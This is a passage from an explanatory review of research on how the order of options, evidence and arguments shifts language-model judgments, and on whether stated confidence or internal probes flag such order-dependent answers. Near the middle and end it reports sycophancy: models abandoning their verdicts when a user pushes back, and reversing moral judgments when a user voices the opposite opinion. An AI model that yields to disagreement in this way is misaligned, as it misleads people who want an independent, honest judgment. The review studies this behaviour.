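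Someone who asks a model about two candidates only once gets no such averaging. If the candidates are nearly equal, that person still loses little by following the advice, but the rejected candidate may lose a lot. Likewise, a shopping agent that always breaks ties in favour of the first product gives the second seller no sales.

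## Experiments that change the order of evidence and arguments

A model can also change its conclusion when only the order of the evidence changes and the options stay in the same order. Someone who asks a model how likely a defendant is to be guilty has to put the incriminating evidence either before or after the exonerating evidence. The model should give the same answer in both cases because the facts are the same.

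Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested this by repeating a human experiment with language models. Bartosz Wojciechowski and colleagues had asked 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence attorneys, to read simplified versions of six real criminal cases, and collected 715 final ratings of guilt. Bessis and colleagues translated the cases into English and gave them to two OpenAI models, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2.

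### Guilt ratings in six criminal cases

Each case began with the charges, followed by one block of incriminating evidence and one block of exonerating evidence, in either order. The model then rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half of the trials, it also gave a rating after the first block. Each model completed 720 trials, each in a fresh conversation. The table gives the average final rating.

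| | Two ratings, incriminating part first | Two ratings, incriminating part last | One rating, incriminating part first | One rating, incriminating part last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.00 | 5.77 | 4.54 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o | 4.24 | 6.04 | 3.54 | 4.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.75 | 5.35 | 4.79 | 5.02 |

In every row, ratings were higher when the incriminating evidence came last, which is a recency effect. With two ratings, the difference was 1.80 points for GPT-4o, almost the same as the 1.77 points for people, and 0.60 points for GPT-5.2. The averages for people and GPT-4o crossed the scale's midpoint of 5.5, from the innocent half to the guilty half, while GPT-5.2's average stayed in the innocent half. These averages cover six very different cases and don't show how many individual verdicts would change.

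With one rating, the gaps were 0.84 points for people, 1.23 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 gap is weak evidence on its own, because the software drew a case at random for each trial and an uneven draw of strong and weak cases could produce a gap of that size. Across both procedures combined, after adjusting for differences between cases, GPT-5.2's order effect was much too large to be chance. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 barely changed the pattern of ratings in either model.

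Swapping the blocks also changes how close each one is to the question. Bessis and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models give later arguments more weight or just make more use of nearby text. They suggest adding filler text to distinguish these explanations.

### Asking along the way or only at the end

A model that must give a rating after each block has to judge step by step, but one that gives a single rating can wait until the end of the sequence. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment theory predicts recency for step-by-step judgments of mixed evidence, and people and both models showed it. For a single final judgment, the theory predicts primacy in simple tasks and recency in complex ones. None of the averages showed primacy, so the theory fits the results only if these short cases count as complex.

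Even then, it is hard to explain why asking people for a number halfway through doubled their order effect. If people in complex tasks already update as they read, the request should have made little difference. Qiao and Lagnado, by contrast, found no significant order effect when people judged each side's evidence as a block, though their small test of a single case could have missed a moderate effect.

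The halfway rating affected people and models differently. In people, it pushed the final rating further towards the evidence that came last. The final rating fell from 4.54 to 4.00 when the exonerating evidence came last, and rose from 5.38 to 5.77 when the incriminating evidence came last. In GPT-4o, the halfway rating raised the final rating in both orders. In GPT-5.2, it raised the final rating when the incriminating evidence came last, but made almost no difference when the exonerating evidence did.

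Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model might anchor on its own earlier answer. This could explain why GPT-4o's final rating rose when the incriminating part came first, because its halfway rating was presumably high. But when the exonerating part came first, the halfway rating was presumably low, so anchoring should have lowered the final rating. Instead, the final rating rose most in this order, from 4.77 to 6.04. Bessis and colleagues propose asking an unrelated question at the halfway point to test whether replying twice is enough to cause the shift.

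They also tried three revised prompts, which told the model either to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully and thoroughly, or to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case. The careful-reasoning prompt reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, from an average of about 1.5. The justification prompt increased GPT-5.2's by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. The other four combinations of prompt and model made no reliable difference, and no prompt removed the effect from either model. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning even when told to reason carefully.

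Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026) studied the timing of the question directly in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*. They found that many models had biases in the opposite direction to humans, and that newer models had larger biases than their predecessors.

Both findings contrast with the results from the criminal cases, where GPT-4o closely matched people and the newer GPT-5.2 showed a third of GPT-4o's order effect. Bessis and colleagues compared just two models from one company, so the improvement may not extend to others. The evidence so far doesn't justify assuming that a newer model is less sensitive to evidence order, or that its errors will resemble a person's.

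Models also sometimes show an order effect where people don't. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* used scenarios about a man and a woman in the same profession and varied which of them came first. The order had no significant effect in human data from 2019, but it did affect Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, by amounts that depended heavily on the profession. Leaving aside variation due to other factors, the order accounted for 12% of the variation in Claude's answers, 27% in GPT-4o's and 0.2% in people's. These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because repeated answers from one model tend to vary less than answers from different people, so the same shift makes up a larger share of the model's variation.

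### Competing legal arguments

Criminal cases test how a model weighs facts, whereas in a civil appeal both sides usually accept the facts and argue about the law. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four language models write arguments for both parties in 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A wider range of models, including three of those four, then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and decided who should win. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 set-ups, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning.

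One experiment tested the effect of order by rerunning every trial in which an argument by GPT-5.1 had faced one by GPT-4o, with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the set-up. These two models had shown the largest difference in persuasiveness, which should make it easier to choose between their arguments. Judges of other kinds of text are more likely to change their choice with the order when the two texts are close in quality, so the winner might change even more often between evenly matched advocates.

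The table shows six of the set-ups. The last column estimates how often a model would pick different winners if given the same prompt twice, based on how consistently it decided the cases without any arguments.

| Judge | Winner changed on reversal | Wins for the first party | Disagreement expected from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 51% | 8–15% |
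| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 51% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 44% | 3–6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 12–21% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 41% | 29–41% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 28–40% |

GPT-5-nano changed its decision in more than half of the trials, but the first party still won almost exactly half the time because the changes nearly cancelled out. The model chose whichever party came first in about 30 of every 100 trials and whichever came second in about 28.

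Mistral Small reversed less often but had a much stronger lean, with over 90% of its reversals favouring the second party. Seven of the 20 set-ups had a statistically significant lean, two towards the first party and five towards the second.

Suttle and Lillis argue that random variation explains little of this, because most models usually gave the same verdict when they decided a case repeatedly without arguments. But a model that departs from its usual verdict 8% of the time can disagree with itself on up to 15% of repeated pairs, because either verdict in a pair can be the unusual one. By that standard, Gemini's 11% is no evidence of an order effect, and neither is Magistral's 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Small and GPT-5-nano changed their verdicts much more often than repetition alone would produce. The comparison is rough, because adding two arguments to the prompt could make a model's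 verdicts more or less repeatable. Repeating the full prompt in the same order would measure how often they change by chance.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce reversals. It cut GPT-5-nano's reversal rate from 58% to 31%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model reversed 24% of its decisions, compared with 16% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

### One scientific finding in a list of ten

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* moves a single piece of evidence rather than swapping two opposing blocks. Its questions, such as whether a drug makes a gene more active in a certain type of cancer cell, come from real biological data. It compares the probability a model gave when one strong supporting result came first in a list of neutral filler with the average probability when the same result came fourth, seventh or tenth.

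The differences are in decibans, a logarithmic unit for odds. An increase of ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten, and an increase of one multiplies them by about 1.26. The table converts each difference into the probability a model would give with the strong result first, if it gave 50% with that result later. Ibis0 is a version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities for such questions.

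| Model | Difference when the result comes first | Equivalent change from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 decibans | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 48.4% |

Four models showed primacy, two gave slightly more weight to the result when it came later, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable difference. Reasoning reduced the advantage of the first position by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0, which turned Ibis0's small primacy effect into a small recency effect. The classifier, which returns a probability directly instead of writing one, showed the largest effect. It also made the most accurate forecasts of any model tested, so a model can forecast well and still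 be affected by order.

All these effects are much smaller than those in the criminal cases, where GPT-4o's average moved by 20 percentage points with two ratings, if the guilt scale is treated as running from 0% to 100%. One likely reason is that nothing in the scientific test's filler counts against the strong result, and belief-adjustment theory predicts order effects mainly for mixed evidence. The small effects in the two frontier models are therefore reassuring about long lists with one important item, but less so about disputes.

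The test also shows that comparing only two positions can miss an order effect. Ibis0 without reasoning gave the result about as much extra weight in last place as in first, so an experiment that only swapped two blocks between those places would have found no effect.

Plain numbers can produce order effects too. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models received data points gradually, with the most informative first, the least informative first or in random order. Their final beliefs depended on the order, although the full set of points was the same. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting a curve to scattered points, reached the same final state whatever the order.

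### Conflicting documents

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, and those documents sometimes contradict each other. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, built 802 factual questions, each paired with a Wikipedia-style passage and a few short database entries. Either source was enough to answer the question, but the researchers altered one to support a wrong answer. They warned the 12 models in the prompt that the sources might conflict.

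Zhao and colleagues compared models' accuracy when the correct source came first and when it came last. The table shows the difference in percentage points for six models. A positive number means the model was more accurate when the correct source came first.

| Model | Passage correct, database wrong | Database correct, passage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +10.48 | +1.62 |
| Open-Mistral-7B | +8.48 | +8.10 |
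| o3-mini | +0.24 | +0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.50 | −6.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −3.74 | −7.60 |

Across all 12 models and both kinds of conflict, accuracy was higher with the correct source first in 12 of the 24 comparisons and with it last in the other 12. The three reasoning models generally had smaller gaps, and OpenAI's o3-mini was the least affected by order. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Which order gives higher accuracy can also depend on the scoring. When the database was wrong, Llama-3.1-8B did 4.74 points better with the correct source first if only a completely correct answer counted, but 4.72 points worse on a measure that gives partial credit. The choice of measure matters because models sometimes listed both answers.

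*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) gave models one claim from the user and another from a document, and found that they consistently relied more on whichever came immediately before the question. This pattern is more uniform than the one Zhao and colleagues found, which may be because a single assertion is much shorter than a set of passages and database entries. A recency effect can therefore be consistent within one experimental design and still not carry over to another.

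### Clinical cases

Medicine is an obvious place to test evidence order in models, because doctors give more weight to the findings they receive last. The closest experiment is *Ask WhAI* (2025), a simulation in which language models play a pediatrician, a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a rheumatologist. The order in which the pediatrician met the three specialists significantly changed how strongly it believed in a diagnosis.

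This evidence is weaker than it appears. The rheumatologist scores also depended on whether a psychiatrist or a neurologist had come before, so the specialists may have given different advice in different orders. If they did, both the pediatrician's evidence and its order changed. A stricter test would follow the one on family physicians and give a model one patient's history, examination and laboratory results in two orders, without changing the wording.

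The arrangement of the questions also affected the model's answers in the simulation. When the model had to make a diagnosis and then justify its belief in a specific one, it tended to move from caution towards belief, apparently to stay consistent with its own answer. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis and then asks why it is right could therefore get a more committed opinion without supplying new evidence.

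### Is there a general pattern?

Whether models show primacy or recency varies across these experiments, even for a single model. The clearest example is GPT-4o, which showed strong recency in the criminal cases but did better on conflicting documents when the correct source came first. Models also differed from each other, with some favouring the first party and others the second in the same legal cases.

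When two opposing pieces of evidence come just before a question, models more often favor the later one (recency). This happened in the criminal cases, in the conflicts between users and documents, and in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, even when the sources had no dates. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models chose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. They mostly followed the latest outcome, while people took more of their past experience into account. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment didn't rearrange a fixed set of outcomes.

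*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found primacy just as consistently in a different setting, using Google's Gemma 4 and varied prompts. The direction of the effect was reliable, but the effect was about five times as large in some conditions as in others. A model with a known direction can therefore show a negligible effect with one prompt and a large one with another.

Whether the pieces of evidence conflict seems to predict the size of an order effect better than any rule about direction. The scientific test, which used neutral filler, produced shifts of a few percentage points at most in frontier models, while disputes in court produced many reversals. But these experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that conflict is the cause. A proper test would measure the order effect with one strong finding placed among ten that contradict it, and then among ten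 neutral ones.

### When the sequence carries meaning

Some of these effects might be reasonable. People often use later statements to correct or qualify earlier ones, and they may save their best argument for last. Bessis and colleagues suggest that models could have learned this pattern from their training text. Giving more weight to later evidence is even easier to justify in a conversation, where a user who responds to a model's guilt rating with more evidence seems to be challenging that rating. This might help explain why asking for two ratings enlarged the order effect in both models.

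The objection is weaker where the setting fixes the order. The prosecution normally presents its case before the defence, whether or not the defendant is guilty. A judge who acquitted because the defence spoke last would be making a mistake, even if people often put the important point last in ordinary conversation.

A model that treated later material as an update should consistently favour whatever comes last. That explanation can't account for GPT-4o's better results with the correct source first, or for GPT-5-nano's reversals, which split almost evenly between the two positions.

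If a prompt gives the date of each source, a model does not need to infer from their order which is newer. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, dates did not remove the effect of position overall, but Gemma models were accurate in either order, so a model can follow the dates and ignore position. Labels marking the more reliable source worked less well than dates, and the Qwen3 models were again more sensitive to order than Gemma.

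Suttle and Lillis measured how conversation changes the effect of an argument on a model's verdict. They had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the losing side, either in a fresh prompt containing only the facts and the argument or as a reply to the model's verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its original verdict in 11% of trials with the fresh prompt and 55% with the reply. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking, the rates were 29% and 88%. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning departed from its verdict slightly less often with the reply, in 11% of trials compared with 17% with the fresh prompt.

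The reply shows that the user disagrees, but that has no bearing on which party should win an appeal. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the person they are talking to. Someone who wants an independent opinion from such a model may do better to give it both sides' arguments in one prompt than to raise the objections after it has answered.

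## Does stated confidence fall when order changes the answer?

Someone who asks a model for advice once can't tell whether a different order would have changed the advice. Stated confidence would help if it were lower when order changes the advice. Xi and colleagues ran the most direct test of this on Qwen3-14B, an open model that reasons before it answers and then states its confidence from 1 to 100. They gave it 1,502 MMLU questions, each in four option orders and five times per order. They then grouped the questions by whether the model's most common answer stayed the same across orders.

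| Qwen3-14B's most common answer | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in all four orders | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| Changed with the order | 84.8% | 42.0% |
| The same wrong answer in all four orders | 88.9% | 4.4% |

Stated confidence was only 9 points lower on questions where order changed the answer, while accuracy was 57 points lower. The model was overconfident by 43 points on these questions. It was even more confident in wrong answers that it gave in every order, so its stated confidence was a slightly better guide to whether an answer would change than to whether it was right.

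Some of the changes may be random. If a model picks two options about equally often, its most common answer can differ between two sets of five tries even when the order stays the same. That matters little to someone who asks once, since the answer is unreliable either way. A bigger limitation is that the results are averages, so they don't show how many unstable answers a person would catch by distrusting any answer with stated confidence below, say, 90%.

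### Decision models

*Maya a1* tested Laya, a small open decision model that returns probabilities rather than text, on 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options. The study used every rotation of the 3- and 5-option lists and six random orders of the 12-option lists. Reordering the options changed Laya's answer on 25.8% of the questions. That share was 53.9% in the third of questions where Laya was least confident, 15.8% in the middle third and 7.6% in the most confident third.

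The third of questions on which Laya was least confident contained 171 of the 245 that flipped. Someone who asked again whenever Laya's confidence was that low would have checked 70% of the unstable answers. These were worth checking because Laya got only 41.6% of the flipped questions right, compared with 78.6% of the others. Even in the most confident fifth, 2.6% of the questions flipped.

Two features of the study make low confidence look like a better warning than it would be in use. The study averaged Laya's confidence over all the orders of a question, which removes some random variation, but a user sees the confidence from only one order. More than a third of the questions were also in languages that this version of Laya handled poorly, so low confidence may partly have distinguished those languages from English, where the flip rate was 19.7%.

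Asking again with the options reordered does not always show that an answer depends on order either. Testing two random orders identified 77% of the unstable questions with three options, but only 48% of those with twelve.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, avoided the averaging problem by using the confidence from a single order. They gave Jev, the commercial decision model, 1,850 pairs of answers, each in both orders. Of these, 1,500 came from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct and the judge often has to work out which. Reversing the order changed Jev's verdict on 3.7% of the RewardBench pairs and 11.1% of the JudgeBench pairs.

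Jev's confidence was lower on almost all of the verdicts that flipped. When its confidence in the first order was below 60%, its verdict flipped 46% of the time. When it was 90% or more, only 3 of 1,293 verdicts flipped. A smaller test showed the same pattern. Jev judged 100 prompts, each with four candidates shown in four rotated orders. Its choice changed on 13 prompts, and its average confidence was below 56% on each of them.

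Low confidence is a warning that produces many false alarms. Jev gave less than 90% confidence on 557 pairs, and reversing the order changed its verdict on only 92 of them, about one in six. This many false alarms is acceptable if checking a verdict means sending another cheap request, but less so if it means paying an expert.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found something similar in eight decision models. Its tests changed the order of the answers or added irrelevant cues such as an emotional tone, and most of them mainly reversed verdicts that the models had been unsure of. It also found that a well-calibrated model could still be biased, since the answers that flip can be a small part of the total.

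### Large models that write their probabilities

Li and colleagues also tested 14 language models, including several large ones from 2026. Each model had to name the better answer and write a probability for each answer, without giving reasons. These probabilities are stated confidences, like Qwen3-14B's, but in a different format. The table shows seven of these models and Jev. The last two columns are approximate because they combine separate counts from the study.

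| Judge | Pairs that flipped | Share of flips at 90% confidence or more | Flip rate at 90% or more | Flip rate below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 16% | 0.4% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.2% | 52% | 2.4% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.7% | 32% | 1.8% | 23% |
| Jev | 5.1% | 3% | 0.2% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.0% | 16% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 64% | 5.9% | 30% |
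| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.1% | 70% | 7.9% | 29% |

Every judge in the table flipped several times as often when its confidence was below 90%, so stated confidence carried some information about whether order would change the verdict. But if a model is nearly always confident, most of its flips can still occur at high confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated at least 90% confidence on 92% of the pairs. Only 2.4% of those verdicts flipped, but they made up 40 of its 77 flips, so users would have had no warning from its stated confidence in just over half of the cases where order changed the verdict.

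A model can often state high confidence without those verdicts flipping when the order changes. GPT-6 Astra stated confidence of 90% or more on 87% of the pairs, nearly as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of those verdicts flipped. With about 1,600 such pairs, the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.2%.

Some of the flips are probably random. Li and colleagues repeated 48 requests twice without changing them, and GPT-5.4 changed its decision in 5 of the 96 repeats. It flipped about as often when the order was reversed, so the order may have had little effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B each changed a decision only once in the repeats, so chance probably doesn't explain most of Qwen3.5-27B's flips.

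A judge that flips its answer but states 90% in both orders is 40 points too high on average by the 50% standard. Averaging its probability for the same answer across both orders corrects this. If it gives answer A 95% in one order and 5% in the other, the average is 50%. Li and colleagues found that this averaging raised the AUROC for separating Gemini 3.1 Pro's right verdicts from its wrong ones from 0.817 to 0.905, although its accuracy hardly changed. The second order added information about likely errors that the model's confidence in the first order lacked. Averaging made almost no difference to the AUROC for GPT-6 Astra or Jev, whose confidence in the first order already contained most of that information.

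### When one question is reordered

A model's stated confidence can also change when the same question is presented in a different order. Qwen3-14B's confidence varied very little, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across orders.

This steadiness is not useful when almost every number is near 90%. A model that always wrote exactly 90% would have a deviation of zero, the best possible score, but the user would learn nothing from its confidence. A small deviation is useful only if the numbers also differ widely between questions and are low on the questions the model often gets wrong.

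The deviation also compares confidence in whichever option the model chose, so it can stay near zero while the implied probability that a particular option is right falls sharply, as in the job example.

Jev's confidence changed more than Qwen3-14B's, but it was still the better warning that order might change the answer. Reversing a pair changed it by 4.5 points on average, and with four candidates the gap between its highest and lowest confidence averaged 10 points. If a model is 55% confident in an answer, a small change can take it below 50% and reverse the verdict. Readers can easily anticipate that flip from the first confidence score, but not a jump from 90% for one answer to 90% for the other.

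In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), order appears to have changed a model's diagnoses but not its confidence. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, read 45 invented cases and decided whether each patient's cognitive problems came from an Alzheimer-type disorder or from depression. Listing depression first roughly halved the odds that the model would choose Alzheimer's. If it would otherwise have chosen Alzheimer's for a case half the time, it would now do so about a third of the time.

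Average confidence fell by only 1.7 points, a change that chance could explain. Replacing lettered options with named ones lowered it by 3.2 points, so the format of the options had a clearer effect on confidence than their order did. But the study is a small pilot and gives no margin of error for the shift in diagnoses.

### A better signal inside the model

Qwen3-14B's hidden states contained more information about its unstable answers than its stated confidence did. Hidden states are long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Xi and colleagues trained a linear probe, a formula that weights these numbers, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. The probe uses the hidden state from after the model has finished reasoning, just before it writes its answer.

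The probe's scores averaged 57.3% on questions where the answer changed with the order and 90.9% where the answer was correct in every order. This gap of 34 points compares with 9 points for the model's written confidence. The probe was still 15 points too high on the unstable questions, but its scores there were low enough to give a reader good reason to check those answers.

A low probe score gives little help in choosing a different answer. Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that a model had given to the same question over repeated attempts, using factual questions without listed options. The probe scored the right answer higher in only 65% of pairs. It mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from questions it could not. Someone who gets different recommendations from two orders therefore can't rely on the higher score to choose between them.

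Users of commercial models usually have no access to hidden states, so Xi and colleagues tried to teach the model to write the probe's scores itself. They had Qwen3-14B answer each training question 20 times, with a new random option order each time. They replaced the confidence in its responses with the probe's score and trained the base version of the model on 9,500 of the edited responses. In one example from their factual questions, the model had wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The edited response kept that answer but gave 66% confidence.

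| Retrained model's most common answer | Probe on the original model | Stated confidence after retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all four orders | 90.9% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| Changed with the order | 57.3% | 62.2% | 45.0% |
| The same wrong answer in all four orders | 67.4% | 69.4% | 6.0% |

Retraining cut overconfidence on unstable questions from 43 points to 17 and lowered overall ECE from 0.085 to 0.023, while overall accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 84%. The improvement came from the new confidence numbers in the training responses. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on unedited responses to factual questions, its confidence remained nearly as inaccurate as before.

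Retraining doubled the deviation across orders, from 1.8 to 3.6 points. By that measure alone, it made the model worse, but the numbers became informative because they covered a wider range.

Xi and colleagues also tried a more obvious label, the share of the 20 attempts that were correct. A model trained on these labels stated an average confidence of 51.4% on its unstable questions, closer to its accuracy of 44.0%. But when it received an identical prompt again, its confidence varied with a standard deviation of about 20 points, compared with 9 for the model trained on probe scores. A person who sees only one stated confidence gets little benefit from the more accurate average, because that number could easily be 20 points away from it.

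Neither method solved the problem of consistent mistakes. The model trained on probe scores was more confident in wrong answers that never changed than in answers that depended on the order. Shuffling the options would not expose those mistakes either, because the model gives the same wrong answer in every order. Xi and colleagues tested only two open models, the larger with 14 billion parameters, and only on questions with short, checkable answers.

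### Why a written number can stay high

Training is one likely reason. Developers of reasoning models commonly reward correct final answers, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so the reward doesn't push the model's confidence to be accurate. Laya's training, by contrast, uses a scoring rule whose expected reward is highest when the probabilities match the true chances.

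Rewarding accurate confidence during training may not be enough to correct overconfidence. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a penalty for the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Over 437 training steps, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. This shows that overconfidence is hard to change, but they had done little to tune the method, so such training might still work.

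The format in which a model gives its confidence may also matter. A decision model's probabilities for the listed options have to add up to 100%, while a single written number has no such constraint. For incompatible answers to the same factual question, Qwen3-14B's stated confidences added up to 229% on average, and retraining reduced this to 138%. The large models in the study by Li and colleagues had to divide 100% between two answers, which could be one reason their numbers gave a better warning. But those models also differ from Qwen3-14B in size and had a different task. Asking one model for confidence in both formats would show how much the format contributes.

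A model's stated confidence can be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the probabilities it assigns to its words. Xi and colleagues measured the average token probability of Qwen3-14B's answers to factual questions from TriviaQA. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.636, compared with 0.825 for stated confidence. A reasoning model usually reaches an answer before writing it out, so the final words may be nearly certain even when the reasoning was shaky. Kang's survey experiment found the same near-certainty in answers that reversed when the question order changed.

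Stated confidence may also measure a model's readiness to commit to an answer rather than the chance that the answer is right. Xi and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kumaran, which found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. That would help explain why a model can write 85% in both orders even when its answer changes. In each conversation it has reasoned its way to one option, and the number would reflect its readiness to commit to that option. Qwen3-14B's higher confidence in consistent mistakes than in unstable answers fits this account but doesn't prove it.

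### Conflicting evidence and second questions

Order effects tend to be larger when evidence conflicts, so a warning would be most useful then. Nazzal used medical cases to test how GPT-4.1 nano's confidence responds to conflicting evidence, but did not test how it responds to the order of the evidence. Average confidence was 81% when cases were clear, 77% when they included conflicting signs of both conditions, and 71% when they lacked useful information such as test results.

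Conflicting cases also tend to favour one diagnosis less strongly overall. After adjusting for that, Nazzal found that missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points, while conflict lowered it by only 0.1. The small effect of conflict may be correct, because in probability theory only the balance of the evidence matters once both sides have been weighed. A case with strong evidence on both sides can therefore justify the same confidence as one with weak evidence on one side.

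Stated confidence can be too high when the model misjudges the balance of evidence. In cases that moderately favoured Alzheimer's but included signs of depression, GPT-4.1 nano was right 44% of the time and stated 73% confidence, though these figures come from only nine answers about three cases. In such cases, evidence order could plausibly change the diagnosis without much change in stated confidence.

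People who doubt a recommendation often ask about it again in the same conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that this is a poor way to test an answer. The researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave them advice supposedly from another model, then asked for a final answer. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

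Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, as measured by token probability. If someone swaps the options and asks again in the same chat, the model may therefore repeat an answer it would have changed in a new chat. Showing a model its own answer before asking for its confidence could inflate the confidence it states in the same way, though this experiment did not measure written confidence.

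The models gave advice that opposed their answer much more weight than advice that supported it, and more than Bayes' rule would justify. So if a model changes its answer after an objection, that is weak evidence that the first answer was unstable.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how well agreement across repeated answers predicts such changes. They asked frontier models for moral judgments on 240 short scenarios, 21 times each, and then had a user state the opposite opinion. In ten of the models, the opinion reversed judgments about 40 percentage points more often where the repeated answers had been split than where all 21 had agreed. But unanimous scenarios were so common that they still produced about half of the total effect in the three models most easily swayed by opinion. Similarly, each of Gemini 3.1 Pro's confident verdicts was fairly unlikely to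 flip, but there were enough of them to account for half of its flips.

### Advice in ordinary prose

All of these tests of order and confidence used listed options or pairs of answers, and most had an answer key. None asked for open-ended advice, such as a three-paragraph job recommendation that expresses doubt with phrases like "on balance". Xi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ji and colleagues, who found that the uncertainty a model expresses in words is only loosely related to how much the meaning of its answers varies. This finding is a reason to doubt that hedging would reliably signal when advice depends on order, but it does not test whether it would.

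Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that confidence can stop being a useful sign of error when the task changes. They gave Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 200 general responses to users' questions and asked whether each contained a false claim, without supplying a source to check against. The models agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. Jev's confidence separated its right judgments from its wrong ones no better than chance, although it had separated them well on pairs of answers.

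These experiments also did not vary the order of evidence while asking for a conclusion and a separate confidence rating. The guilt ratings in the criminal cases combine the two, so a higher rating can mean either a different verdict or more certainty in the same one. Order changes those ratings, but this does not show that readers could use them to tell when order has affected the answer.

The evidence on large models is recent but narrow. Most of the large models in the study by Li and colleagues ran with low reasoning effort, and none explained its verdicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but recorded only their verdicts. More reasoning could make a model's confidence more accurate, or it could make the model more confident in whichever answer the order favoured.

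A test closer to real advice would give a model the same decision with the options in two orders, repeating each order several times in fresh conversations. The model would write a recommendation in its own words and then state its confidence. People who had not seen the other versions could rate how certain each recommendation sounded. Readers would have some warning if recommendations sounded less certain, or stated confidence was lower, when the order changed the answer than when it did not. The same test could be run on evidence order by rearranging the facts of a case instead of the options.

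## What happens inside the model

Most of the models in the experiments so far are transformers, a kind of neural network in which the same text can have different effects in different places. A transformer gives each token a hidden state and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention updates a token's hidden state using those of other tokens, giving some more weight than others. In chatbot models, a rule called the causal mask limits attention to the token itself and earlier tokens. This suits models that learn by predicting the next token, because a model that had access to later tokens could just copy the answer.

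### How a model reads two options

Suppose a prompt describes job A, then job B, then asks which one to accept. The hidden states for A's description are the same whatever B pays, because they can't depend on later text. Those for B's description can depend on A's, so they may already reflect that B pays less or is closer to home. The last token of the prompt, from which the model starts its answer, can draw on both descriptions, but only B's hidden states were computed with access to the other job's description. If the user swaps the jobs, the model processes B's description without access to A's.

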